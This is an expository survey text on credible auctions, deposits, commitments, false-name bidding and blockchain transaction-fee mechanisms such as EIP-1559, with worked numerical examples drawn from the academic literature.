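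In a first-price auction, bidders can gain by leaving some of their committed bids unopened. Ana commits to 8, 6 and 4 from three accounts, waits until Ben has revealed a bid of 3, and opens only the 4. In a second-price auction this doesn't help her, because her own bid doesn't set her price, but it does help the seller. Ferreira and Weinberg consider a single buyer who values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a reserve price of 1. An honest seller earns 1. A dishonest seller also commits to a fake bid of 2. If the buyer reveals 2, she opens the fake bid and the buyer, who wins ties, pays 2. If the buyer reveals 1, she leaves the fake bid sealed and collects 1. She earns 1.5 on average, and the buyer can't tell a fake bidder who doesn't reveal from a real one who lost his internet connection.

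Now suppose that anyone who leaves a bid unopened must pay the winner a fine of 1. When the buyer reveals a bid of 1, the seller can open her fake bid and sell nothing, or leave it sealed, collect 1 from the sale and pay the fine of 1. Either way, she ends up with zero. The fake bid now earns her 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1, the same as she would earn by being honest.

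### The credible-auction trilemma

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) models an auctioneer who speaks to each bidder privately. She can break her announced rules as long as everything each bidder observes could have happened if she had followed them. The fake bid of 9.99 against Ana's bid of 10 meets this condition, because a real rival might have bid that much. The paper calls an auction credible if no such undetectable deviation raises the auctioneer's expected revenue.

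The theorem covers optimal auctions, meaning those with the highest expected revenue, in which only the winner pays. It assumes that bidders know their own values, and that these values are independent draws from a single distribution that satisfies a regularity condition. Under those assumptions, no auction has all three of these properties:

- It is static: each bidder sends one sealed message and sees nothing of the others' first.
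- It is strategy-proof: truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.
- It is credible.

Any two are possible, and each pair picks out one familiar format.

| Format, with the best reserve price | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

(For the ascending auction, the theorem also assumes that values come in discrete steps, and it sets aside needlessly long-winded versions of the same sale.)

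If the winner's price depends on the other bids, an auctioneer who has seen them all can charge the highest price that looks plausible. In a credible sealed-bid auction, the winner therefore has to pay his own bid. An ascending auction doesn't need this rule because a bidder discloses only that he is still willing to pay the current price. An auctioneer who invents a rival bid risks losing the sale, since she doesn't know whether the bidder will go higher or quit.

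Akbarpour and Li prove that such fakes don't increase the auctioneer's revenue. Truthful bidding remains best for bidders under any undetectable deviation, so if a deviation earned more, the auctioneer could announce it as the rule and bidders would behave the same way. That is impossible because the original auction already earns as much as any auction can. The argument holds only if the auctioneer has set the best reserve price. When values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the best reserve is 5, and a seller who had announced 3 would gain by faking bids up to 5.

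The ascending auction is slow, and on a blockchain every round takes at least one block and costs every remaining bidder a fee. But it has the strongest guarantee of credibility. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) study a seller who has private information about what the item costs her. She can gain by manipulating the timing and the reserve price during the sale, and even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible, but the ascending auction still is.

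Akbarpour and Li also remark that the problem disappears if bidders announce their bids publicly and simultaneously. A ledger makes bids public but not simultaneous, and commitments provide most of the missing simultaneity.

### The deferred revelation auction

Ferreira and Weinberg get round the trilemma by adding a second round and assuming that the auctioneer can't break standard cryptography. Their deferred revelation auction doesn't need a blockchain. For bidders whose values follow the same regular distribution, it works like this:

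1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment to a bid, and she forwards it to all the others.
2. Each bidder opens the commitment, and she forwards the opened bids too.
3. The highest opened bid wins if it exceeds the reserve. The winner pays the reserve or the second-highest opened bid, whichever is larger.
4. Everyone who committed but didn't open pays a fine to the winner.

Bidding truthfully and opening the bid is an ex post equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each bidder whatever the others' values are, provided the others do the same. This is slightly weaker than a dominant strategy, which would have to be best even if a rival did something bizarre, such as committing to an infinite bid and opening it unless Ana committed to one particular number.

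If the seller always opens a fake bid, it works like a higher reserve price that she chose before seeing any bids. This can't help her on average, because the reserve she announced was already the best one. She profits only by opening the fake bid when it raises the price and hiding it when it would prevent the sale. The fine for not opening a bid makes hiding expensive, but the contract must not pay forfeited deposits to the seller, or she could abandon fake bids for free.

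A small fine may not deter fake bids. Suppose there is one buyer, whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and the reserve is 5. An honest seller sells half the time and earns 2.50 on average. Now suppose she adds a fake bid of 8 and the fine is 1. With probability 0.2 the buyer bids above 8, and she opens the fake and collects 8. With probability 0.3 he bids between 5 and 8, and she hides the fake, collects 5 and pays the fine of 1. Her average is $0.2 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 4 = 2.80$, which is more than she earns honestly. With a fine of 5, hiding the fake earns her nothing and her average falls to 1.60.

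A fake bid of 8 isn't her best choice for every fine. If she picks the best single fake bid for a fine $F$ of up to 5, she earns $2.5 + (5-F)^2/40$.

| Fine | Best fake bid | Seller's expected revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.50 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 2.90 |
| 2 | 6.50 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 5.50 | 2.53 |
| 5 | none | 2.50 |

The gain disappears exactly when the fine reaches the reserve price. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a fine of this size is enough for a broad class of distributions, with any number of bidders and fake bids.

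### How often very high values occur

The class depends on how quickly very high values become rare. Write $F(v)$ for the probability that a bidder's value is at most $v$, and $f(v)$ for the density. The economist Roger Myerson defined the virtual value

$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)},$$

which is what the seller effectively earns by selling to a bidder with value $v$. The fraction is what she gives up to bidders with higher values, who could pretend that theirs was only $v$. The best reserve is the point where $\varphi$ reaches zero. In the example above, $\varphi(v) = 2v - 10$, which gives 5. A distribution is $\alpha$-strongly regular if

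$$\varphi(v') - \varphi(v) \ge \alpha\,(v'-v) \quad\text{for all } v' \ge v.$$

The trilemma assumes plain regularity, which is the case $\alpha = 0$. A distribution with $\alpha = 1$ has a monotone hazard rate, so its tail is no heavier than an exponential distribution's.

A fine equal to the reserve is enough to deter the seller from cheating when $\alpha$ is at least 1. When $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, a larger fine can limit her gain from cheating to any small fraction, but with several bidders it can't always eliminate the gain. When $\alpha$ is 0, there may be no fine large enough to deter her. In Ferreira and Weinberg's example, a buyer's value exceeds $v$ with probability $1/v$ for every $v$ from 1 upwards, so any price $p$ in that range earns the seller $p \times 1/p = 1$ on average. She commits to a series of enormous fake bids, opens those below the buyer's bid and hides the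 rest. With ten suitably spaced fakes she earns at least 9.80 instead of 1, whatever the fine, because she can place the bids so high that she almost never pays it.

If everyone knows that no bidder values the item above some maximum, a fine above that maximum deters fake bids for any distribution of bidders' values, because the seller would lose money on every sale in which she hid a fake bid. But every honest bidder would have to lock up a deposit larger than anyone would pay for the item.

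### Public messages, rising deposits and several items

In the original design, the auctioneer passes on all messages and can choose when each bidder receives them. Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2023), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, describe how the auctioneer could abuse this. At 10:00 she tells Ana that the commit phase is over, and Ana opens her bid. At 10:20 she sends Ben a commitment from an invented bidder, based on what Ana bid. At 11:00 she tells Ben that the commit phase is over, and the auction looks normal to both bidders.

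On a public ledger, everyone sees the same commitments and the same deadline, so the seller has to choose her fake bids blind. Chitra and colleagues prove that this makes the auction fully credible for every $\alpha$ above 0. For $n$ bidders, a reserve of $r$ and $\alpha$ below 1, the deposit in their proof is

$$\frac{r}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{n}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right)^{1/\alpha\,-\,1}.$$

The table compares this, for ten bidders, with Ferreira and Weinberg's formula for private messages. The private version allows some cheating, as long as honesty earns at least 99% of what the best deviation would.

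| $\alpha$ | Deposit with public messages | Deposit with private messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 14 × reserve | 94 × reserve |
| 0.5 | 80 × reserve | 160,000 × reserve |
| 0.25 | about 200,000 × reserve | over $10^{15}$ × reserve |

The ledger helps a great deal, but few people would deposit 80 times the reserve to bid. These deposits are sufficient, and smaller ones may work for particular distributions. Still, the two-round auction looks practical mainly for items whose values don't have heavy tails, which probably excludes much art and many collectible tokens. The result also assumes that the seller can add messages to the ledger but can't delete or delay anyone else's, which isn't true if she is the block producer or can pay one.

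*Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg, 2022) instead lets the deposit grow during the auction. All bidders commit to their bids at the start. The auctioneer then asks whether each bid is at least some amount, and raises that amount by a fixed proportion each round. Bidders who stay in must increase their deposits, and the others drop out. When at most one bidder is left, everyone, including those who dropped out, reveals their bid. Anyone who hid a bid or lied about it loses their deposit to the winner. If a fake bid outlasts a real bidder, the seller's deposit already exceeds anything that bidder would have paid, so she can't profit by hiding the fake bid and selling to him.

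This works for every distribution that has a finite revenue-maximising price, and only high bidders lock up large sums. If the amount doubles each round, it grows from 1 to 1,024 in ten rounds, whereas an ascending auction with steps of 1 would need about a thousand. The expected number of rounds is constant, but Chitra and colleagues note that the worst case has no limit.

When there are several items, the seller can also lie about how many she has. She might announce three concert tickets when she has two, and have one of her fake bidders win the third. Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, prove that the same deposits suffice when the possible sets of winners form a matroid. In a matroid, any part of a possible set is also possible, and a smaller set can always add some member of a larger one and remain possible.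 Identical tickets at one per person satisfy this, as do regional quotas. The condition fails if there are two seats and Ben needs both while Ana and Carla need one each, because neither of them can join Ben as a winner. Ganesh and Zhang also show that the two-round auction isn't credible whenever the possible sets don't form a matroid, and that the deposit can't be smaller than the reserve in the monotone-hazard-rate case.

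### Leaked bids

Credibility concerns what the auctioneer does. Even if she is honest, a bidder may see a rival's bid in time to react to it. In *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (first posted in 2025), Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2026) study designers who can't control who sees what, and they name blockchains as one such setting.

In a first-price auction with unsealed bids, Ana values the item at 10 and bids 5. Ben values it at 7, sees her bid waiting for inclusion in a block and bids 5.01. He wins, although she values the item more. Häfner and colleagues call an equilibrium leakage-proof if no participant uses leaked information. They prove that a designer can guarantee the same expected payoffs under every possible pattern of leaks only if the mechanism has such an equilibrium. Second-price and ascending auctions have one, but first-price auctions may not. Sealed-bid formats therefore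 involve a tradeoff, because the second-price auction resists leaks but needs an honest auctioneer, while the first-price auction resists a dishonest auctioneer but is vulnerable to leaks. When a single item is for sale, the seller loses no revenue by using only leakage-proof mechanisms.

A Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts, can also be leakage-proof if only one bidder at a time can respond. Otherwise, a rival who saw Ana's acceptance waiting for a block could try to get his own in first. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) examines fake bids when bidders can see what other participants do, which is closer to conditions on a ledger than the telephone calls in Akbarpour and Li's model. The Dutch auction is the only optimal auction that passes the paper's stricter test. It passes because a fake buyer who accepts early leaves the seller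 with the item.

Even when bids are sealed, the ledger shows how many accounts have committed, and in a first-price auction this number affects what people bid. With values spread evenly from 0 to 10, Ana's equilibrium bid is 5 against one rival and 9 against nine rivals. A seller could add eight empty commitments and never open them, which would raise Ana's bid from 5 to 9 if she believes the count. If she wins, the seller receives 4 more, so the trick is profitable only if the eight forfeited deposits total less than 4. In a second-price auction, Ana's best bid doesn't depend on the number of rivals.

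### Bids that anyone can open

Deposits discourage people from hiding bids, but they can punish honest bidders. If a block producer keeps Ana's reveal out of every block until the deadline, she loses both the item and her deposit. A timed commitment avoids this by sealing the bid inside a puzzle that anyone can solve with a long series of calculations. Each calculation needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed it up. The bid then opens whether or not Ana cooperates, and a seller can't keep fake bids hidden.

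Somebody has to pay for solving the puzzles, and Li, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Sealed-bid Auctions on Blockchain with Timed Commitment Outsourcing*, find that charging either the bidders or the auctioneer distorts the auction. Their example puzzle takes $10^{13}$ steps, which would take about 28 hours and cost about \$8.90 on a machine that performs $10^8$ steps a second and rents for \$0.32 an hour. If bidders pay, a truthful bidder can win and still lose money. For example, she might value the item at 10 but pay a second price of 9.50 plus a fee of 1. If the auctioneer pays for each puzzle, a bidder can tell an accomplice the answer and share the fee for work that nobody did.

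Li and colleagues combine all the bids into a single puzzle and let solvers compete to open it, rewarding only the first correct solution. Truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy for bidders, while solvers have only the weaker guarantee of Bayesian incentive compatibility. Bidders can also open their own bids, and if all of them do so before anyone solves the puzzle, the contract pays no reward. Without this option, no mechanism can give the auctioneer positive expected revenue while keeping truthful behaviour dominant for bidders and solvers and protecting everyone from a loss. A trusted party must also generate the puzzle's parameters and then erase the secrets behind them, since anyone who kept those secrets could open the bids early.

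### Bidders under several names

Bidders can invent participants too, by bidding through extra accounts. These false-name bids, or Sybil bids, are useless in a second-price auction for one item but can be profitable when two items are sold.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to several items. The contract chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner then pays the amount by which her presence reduces the total value the others receive. If each person has one account, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

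Suppose Ana values each of two items at 6 and the pair at 12. Ben wants only the pair and offers 10. If Ana bids honestly, she wins both items and pays 10, because without her Ben would have received 10. Now suppose she bids 7 for the first item from one account and 7 for the second from another. Together the two accounts offer 14, so they win. Without the first account, Ben would have won and the others would have received 10 in total. With it, they receive the 7 that the second account reported. The first account therefore pays 3, and so does the second. Ana gets both items for 6, although Ben openly offered 10. (Had she bid 10 from each account, she would have paid nothing.)

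Bidding 7 for an item worth 6 carries some risk for Ana, because she would pay 13 in total if Ben had offered 13.50. But she can bid her true value of 6 from each account, pay 4 for each item, and never pay more than the items are worth to her. Using two accounts can also send the items to the wrong person. If Ana valued the pair at only 8, she could still bid 7 twice and win both for a total of 6, even though Ben values the pair more.

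Another payment rule wouldn't solve the problem, because Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) prove in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that no auction of this kind can be both false-name-proof and efficient. False-name-proof means that bidding truthfully from a single account is a dominant strategy, and efficient means that the items always go where their total value is highest. To prove this with the numbers above, suppose some auction had both properties, and Ben offers 10 for the pair.

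1. Ana wants only the first item, at 7, and Carla wants only the second, at 7. Efficiency requires that they win. Ana would also have won by claiming just over 3, and the auction couldn't then have charged her more than that. So it can't charge her more than about 3 when she claims 7, or she would understate her value. The same goes for Carla.
2. Now Ana wants both items, at 7 each. She could pose as the two bidders from the first case, so the auction can't charge her more than about 6 in total.
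3. Finally, Ana wants both items at 4 each. Efficiency requires that Ben win. But Ana can claim 7 each, win both and pay about 6 for items worth 8 to her. Honesty isn't her best strategy, which contradicts the assumption.

Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG is safe from false names if an extra bidder never adds more to the total value when more bidders are already present. The example violates this condition. An account that bids 7 for the second item adds nothing if only Ben is there, since his 10 still wins, but it raises the total from 10 to 14 if Ana's first account is there as well. This difference of 4 is what she saves. The condition holds if bidders treat the items as substitutes, for instance when the seller offers identical units and nobody values an extra unit more than the one before. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives a related condition that concerns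 only the other bidders' combined valuation. False names can be profitable when there are bidders like Ben, who value the pair at more than the sum of its parts.

A designer who expects such bidders can sell everything as one bundle, which turns the sale back into a single-item auction. When Ana and Carla each want one item at 7, bundling gives the pair to Ben and produces a value of 10 instead of 14. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes a false-name-proof design that did better than bundling in simulations. However, *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) reports that, under mild conditions, any false-name-proof auction of $m$ items in the worst case achieves at most $2/(m+1)$ of the best possible value, which is two thirds for two items and one fifth for nine.

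Extra accounts become more useful if their owner can abandon them afterwards, a problem that *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) analyses. Suppose Ana wants only the first item, which she values at 7, and Ben again offers 10 for the pair. If she bids honestly, she loses. If she also uses a second account to bid 10 for the other item, both accounts win, the first pays nothing and the second owes 3, so she gains 4 overall. If she then abandons the second account without paying, she gets the first item for free. To deter this, a contract has to hold a deposit from the second account that exceeds the 3 it owes.

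Bidding under false names resembles collusion by one person, but a mechanism that protects against false names doesn't necessarily protect against collusion, or vice versa. Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG can be false-name-proof and still let two real bidders gain by agreeing to understate their values. Contracts make such agreements easier to enforce. Posted prices have the opposite weakness. If Ana, Ben and Carla all want an item at the posted price and the contract picks an account at random, Ana can raise her chance from one third to five sixths by entering ten accounts instead of one.

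### The cost of an extra account

Textbook mechanism design implicitly treats extra accounts as infinitely expensive, and most work on false names treats them as free. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, allow any cost $c$ per account. In Ana's two-item auction, a second account would not have been worth opening if it had cost more than 4. On most blockchains an account costs far less than that, and a refundable deposit adds only the cost of locking up the money.

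Their simplest example is a reward of 10 that a contract divides equally among accounts. Three other accounts are present and each account costs 0.10. With $x$ accounts, a participant earns

$$\frac{10x}{x+3} - 0.1x,$$

which is 2.40 for one account and 3.80 for two. The best number is 14, which earns 6.84. The cost per account would have to reach 1.50, or 15% of the whole reward, before a single account was best. If the other three accounts belong to three people who reason the same way, each of the four opens about 19 accounts in equilibrium, and together they spend roughly 7.50 to divide 10.

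Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's remedy is to shrink the total reward as more accounts join. If accounts are free, a participant gains nothing from a second one only if each account's share at least halves whenever another joins. If the share exactly halves, one account would get 10, two would get 5 each, three would get 2.50 each and four would get 1.25 each. Four honest participants would therefore receive only 5 of the 10 in total, because the contract cannot verify that their accounts belong to different people.

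They also show that binding commitments can break mechanisms that extra accounts alone would not. One of their examples is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. Ana and Ben each produce 4, so the price is 4 and each earns 16. If Ana splits her production between two accounts, she gains nothing as long as she controls both, because only her total matters. But she can lock the second account into a contract that makes it behave like an independent firm. Ben now faces two rivals and cuts his output to 3. Each of the three firms earns 9, so Ana's total profit rises to 18 and Ben's falls to 9.

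## Transaction fees: mechanisms run by a self-interested block producer

Every bid, complaint and payment in the earlier examples reaches its contract as a transaction, which needs space in a block. Ethereum measures this space in gas, a unit of computational work. A plain transfer of money uses 21,000 gas, and a contract call usually uses more. The guide *Gas and fees* on Ethereum's website gives the block limit as 60 million gas, enough for about 2,850 plain transfers. When more transactions are waiting than a block can hold, their senders compete for space by offering fees.

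The block producer runs this auction and can leave out any bid, add its own transactions and order everything as it likes. The order matters mainly for trades, which the next section covers. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2021) divides a fee mechanism into an allocation rule for choosing transactions, a payment rule for what each sender pays the producer, and a burning rule for how much money the protocol destroys. The protocol calculates the payments and burns from the block's contents and enforces them, but the allocation rule is only a recommendation because the producer decides what the block contains. The producer can deviate from it openly, unlike the auctioneer in Akbarpour and Li's model, who had to hide her deviations from the bidders.

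### What a fee mechanism should guarantee

Suppose transaction $t$ takes up $s_t$ units of space and its sender values immediate inclusion at $v_t$ per unit. If it gets in, the sender pays $p_t$ per unit to the producer and the protocol burns a further $q_t$ per unit. The sender gains

$$(v_t - p_t - q_t)\,s_t,$$

or zero if the transaction stays out. A mechanism is user incentive compatible if, as long as the producer follows the allocation rule, every user has a dominant strategy for maximising this gain.

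The producer's gain depends on which real transactions $R$ and fake transactions $F$ it puts in the block. If each unit of space costs it a small amount $\mu$, it earns

$$\sum_{t \in R} p_t s_t \;-\; \sum_{t \in F} q_t s_t \;-\; \mu \sum_{t \in R \cup F} s_t.$$

A block producer that adds a fake transaction pays itself, so it loses only the burned part of the fee and the block space the transaction takes up. A mechanism is incentive compatible for the producer if, for every set of waiting bids, the producer earns the most by following the allocation rule and adding no fake transactions. This definition assumes the producer counts only its income from the current block, which Roughgarden calls being myopic.

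The producer and the users may also make a private deal. Payments between them cancel out when their gains are added together, which leaves

$$\sum_{t} (v_t - q_t - \mu)\,s_t.$$

Roughgarden calls a mechanism off-chain-agreement-proof if there is a bidding rule for users such that no deal could make the producer and all the users better off than following the rule does. The rule must never make anyone pay more than their value, but it doesn't have to be truthful. Everyone might bid half their value, for example. He proves that this definition is equivalent to requiring the outcome under the rule to maximise the joint gain of the producer and users.

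Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, define a stronger condition than off-chain-agreement-proofness, which rules out only deals that take money from the protocol. They call a mechanism $c$-side-contract-proof if the producer and up to $c$ users can't raise their combined gain by departing from honest conduct while everyone else's bids stay the same. This condition also rules out deals that take money from other users.

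### One block under three pricing rules

In this example, a block has room for three transactions of equal size. Ana values a place at 10, Ben at 8, Carla at 3 and Dan at 2. Space costs the producer nothing.

A first-price auction isn't incentive compatible for users. If the others bid their values, Ana can get in by bidding 2.01, so she has no reason to bid her full value of 10. The producer does best by taking the three highest bids, as intended, because a fake transaction would only take up a place that somebody would have paid for. Private deals don't help either. If everyone bids half their value, the three people with the highest values get in, and the joint gain is 21, the maximum possible.

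A second-price auction normally charges the highest losing bid, but the ledger doesn't record losing bids. The usual substitute is to charge everyone the lowest bid in the block, which makes truthful bidding nearly optimal for users. Carla, whose bid of 3 sets the price, could lower it by bidding 2.01, but in a block of several hundred transactions she would gain little, because the lowest winning bid and the highest losing one are almost the same. The producer, however, can profit by adding a fake bid. If it follows the rules, Ana, Ben and Carla pay 3 each and it earns 9. Replacing Carla's bid with a fake bid of 8 raises its earnings to 16, because Ana and Ben then pay 8 each.

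The second-price auction also shows how the two notions of collusion differ. The honest outcome gives a joint gain of 21, so no deal could make all four users and the producer better off. But if Carla bids 7.99 at the producer's request, she, Ana and Ben each pay 4.99 more. The producer can return Carla's extra payment, and together she and the producer gain 9.98 at Ana's and Ben's expense.

Now suppose the protocol posts a price of 5 and burns it. Ana and Ben buy, and Carla and Dan stay out. No bid can change the price, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. The producer earns nothing whatever it does, and a fake transaction would cost it 5. The producer has no reason to help Carla get into the block, because that would burn 5 to give her something worth 3. All the requirements hold, including side-contract-proofness, but only because the price happened to be about right. At a price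 of 20 the block would be empty, and at a price of 1 all four people would want the three places.

### EIP-1559

Ethereum used a first-price auction until August 5, 2021, and Bitcoin still does. The replacement came from Ethereum Improvement Proposal 1559, or EIP-1559, by Ethereum's founder Vitalik Buterin. It works like a posted price that adjusts after every block. If block $h$ had base fee $b_h$ and used $g_h$ gas, and the target is $T$, the next base fee is

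$$b_{h+1} = b_h\left(1 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{g_h - T}{T}\right).$$

The target is half of the maximum because the protocol can measure demand only from the transactions included in blocks. If every block were full, block usage wouldn't show whether the base fee was right or far too low. Suppose the limit is 60 million gas, the target is 30 million, and the base fee is 10 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency). After a block that uses 45 million gas, the base fee rises by 6.25% to 10.625 gwei. It would instead rise to 11.25 gwei after a full block or fall to 8.75 gwei after an empty one. Twenty full blocks in a row, which take about four minutes, raise it about tenfold.

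Each sender sets a fee cap and a tip for the block producer. The sender pays the base fee, which the protocol burns, plus the tip, but never more than the cap. Suppose Ana sets a cap of 15 and a tip of 2. If the base fee is 10, she pays 12. If the base fee is 14, she pays 15 and the producer gets only 1. If the base fee is 16, she has to wait.

Without tips, a producer would have no financial reason to include any transactions. The *EIP 1559 FAQ*, written while Ethereum still relied on mining, put the necessary tip at about 0.8 gwei. Fuller blocks spread more slowly through the network, and the tip compensated miners for the added risk that a rival's block would replace theirs.

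Burning the base fee stops the producer from refunding it. If the producer kept the price of 5 in the example above, Carla could pay it and get 3 back privately. She would gain 1, the producer would gain 2, and the posted price would apply only to people who hadn't arranged a discount. When the protocol burns the 5, the producer has to fund any refund with its own money.

Burning part of the fees in a first-price auction would instead encourage payments outside the protocol. If the protocol burned half of every bid, Ana could bid almost nothing on the ledger and pay the producer directly. She can't avoid the base fee this way, because it depends only on earlier blocks and everyone has to pay it. The protocol could also share the base fee among the producers of later blocks instead of burning it. Roughgarden finds that this gives the same incentives, but producers' income would then vary with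 demand, whereas burning makes the currency's supply vary.

His main theorem about EIP-1559 has two conditions. The base fee $r$ must not be excessively low, meaning that everyone willing to pay $r + \mu$ fits into the block:

$$\sum_{t:\, v_t \ge r+\mu} s_t \;\le\; 2T.$$

Also, nobody may bid more than their value $v_t$. Bidding the smaller of $r+\mu$ and $v_t$ is then a dominant strategy. In practice, the sender sets the cap to what the transaction is worth and the tip to the producer's cost $\mu$, which Roughgarden calls the obvious optimal bid.

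The guarantee fails when demand jumps and the base fee hasn't caught up. With room for three transactions and a base fee of 1, all four users want to get in, and the producer picks the three highest tips. Ana now has to guess how much Dan will tip, just as she would in a first-price auction. Roughgarden also describes a "tipless" version, in which the tip is fixed and truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy even when demand jumps. But the producer would then have no reason to prefer Ana to Dan. If the producer left her out, she would be willing to pay it privately for Dan's place. The table gives Roughgarden's results for six designs.

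| Mechanism | Dominant bid for users | Producer follows the rules | No off-chain deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-price | no | yes | yes |
| First-price, part of each bid burned | no | yes | no |
| Second-price | almost | no | almost |
| EIP-1559 | unless the base fee is too low | yes | yes |
| EIP-1559, producer keeps part of the base fee | unless the base fee is too low | yes | no |
| Tipless | yes | yes | unless the base fee is too low |

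### How people bid under EIP-1559

The exception doesn't come up often. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, counted 5,840 full blocks among the 256,595 that Ethereum produced between January 1 and February 5, 2024, or about 2.3%. These are probably not a random sample, though, since blocks fill up during price swings and popular token launches, when having a transaction included quickly is worth the most.

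Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, compared blocks just before and just after the change in August 2021, and recorded when each transaction first reached the network to measure how long it waited. Roughgarden had predicted that fees wouldn't fall, since no fee mechanism can do much about demand exceeding supply, and they didn't. But the bids were consistent with the obvious optimal bid, and people who used the new format paid less than those who kept bidding the old way. Prices within a block also became more similar as more people switched. Under the earlier first-price auction, the median price in an ordinary block was roughly three times the 10th-percentile price, according to the *EIP 1559 FAQ*.

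Waiting times also fell, even for people who kept the old format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to easier bidding and blocks that can expand, but they can't separate the two effects. But the rate at which competing blocks split the chain rose by about 3%, and profits from ordering trades became a much larger share of producers' income, mainly because the protocol now burned the base fee.

A sudden surge in demand is a harder test. Ethereum sells separate space for blobs, bulky data that other networks post to it, and this space has its own base fee. *The Early Days of the Ethereum Blob Fee Market and Lessons Learnt* (2025) describes a surge in which the blob base fee rose by about 15 orders of magnitude in six hours. That figure exaggerates the shortage because the fee started from almost nothing. Even so, theory would predict a bidding war in tips while the base fee was catching up,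 but senders raised their tips only about tenfold.

### Urgent and patient users

Roughgarden's model gives each user a value for getting into the current block but leaves out the cost of waiting. *Strategic Users in a Priority Queue with Bulk Service on Blockchains* (2026) derives users' best bids from their delay costs, then infers those costs from Bitcoin's transaction records. *Online Block Packing and Multidimensional EIP-1559* (2025) points out that no major blockchain lets users bid according to how urgent their transaction is. It also notes that researchers have studied EIP-1559's incentives far more than the total value its blocks deliver, and it analyses that value for versions of EIP-1559 with several scarce resources, assuming that users are perfectly patient.

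A tip is only a rough way to express urgency. According to *Temporal Liquidity Crossing for Blockchains* (2026), Ethereum's rules don't require producers to order transactions by tip. The standard software does so by default, but a high tip doesn't guarantee any particular place in the block. If the base fee is 10 and Dan, a patient user, will pay at most 8, his transaction can't be included even in last place. The paper proposes matching users like Dan with urgent users, whose extra payments would cover the 2 he is short.

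### Producers who plan ahead or make threats

A producer that cares about later blocks might fill its own block below the target to lower the base fee, hoping that users will then pay higher tips. *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) stresses that the proofs that EIP-1559 is incentive compatible assume myopic producers. Roughgarden answers that a producer who leaves out transactions loses their tips, while the next producer gets the benefit. Producers would therefore have to maintain a cartel in which each member gains by cheating. He noted in 2021 that nobody had yet seen lasting collusion of this kind on Bitcoin or Ethereum.

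Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2024), in *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, describe a threat that works even within a single block. In the example with a burned price of 5, the producer earns nothing. Suppose it announces that it will ignore anyone who doesn't pay it an extra 2. Ana would still gain 3 and Ben 1 by paying, so the producer may earn 4. If they refuse, it still earns nothing. None of the standard requirements rules this out, because the producer adds no fake transactions and the extra payments only move money from the users to the producer, which leaves their joint gain unchanged.

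This problem is more serious when users can't wait long. Ganesh and colleagues model one block, but on Ethereum another producer takes over within seconds. The *EIP 1559 FAQ* considers a similar strategy, in which a producer insists on a minimum tip. It concludes that the producer bears the whole cost of turning transactions away, while other producers collect most of the higher tips. This is reassuring for ordinary payments, but much less so for a trade that will be worthless in a minute.

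### Why no mechanism meets every requirement

Roughgarden conjectured in 2021 that no fee mechanism can always satisfy all three of his requirements. Chung and Shi proved a version of this with their stronger notion of collusion. If blocks have limited space, a mechanism that is incentive compatible for users and side-contract-proof against the producer and a single user can never confirm any transaction. This holds even for randomized mechanisms and without any assumption about the producer acting alone.

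For mechanisms without randomness, the proof first shows that the producer can't earn anything. User incentive compatibility means that each user faces a threshold price, set by the others' bids, and gets in at that price by bidding above it. If Ana changes her bid without crossing her threshold, nothing changes for her, so the producer's income can't change either. Otherwise the producer would pay her to submit whichever bid earned it more. If she does cross the threshold, and her value is almost exactly equal to it, she hardly cares whether she gets in, so the producer could again pay her to bid on the more profitable side if its income jumped at that point. The producer's income therefore doesn't depend on any one person's bid. It stays the same as all the bids are lowered to zero, one at a time, and since there is then no money left to pay the producer, its income must have been zero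 from the start.

Suppose that, for some set of bids, the mechanism confirms a user who bids 5. Because block space is limited, there can be more new users who value a place at 6 than the block can hold. At least one of them, say Ana, stays out. The producer earns nothing in any case, so it loses nothing by ignoring the other newcomers. It can ask Ana to bid 5 and run the mechanism on the original bids, with her in place of the user who bid 5. She gets in, pays at most 5 and gains at least 1, which she can share with the producer. The mechanism is therefore not side-contract-proof.

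The first half of the argument holds even if block space is unlimited. A mechanism that satisfies both conditions must pay the producer nothing, so it must burn anything it charges users. EIP-1559 comes close to this when blocks have spare room.

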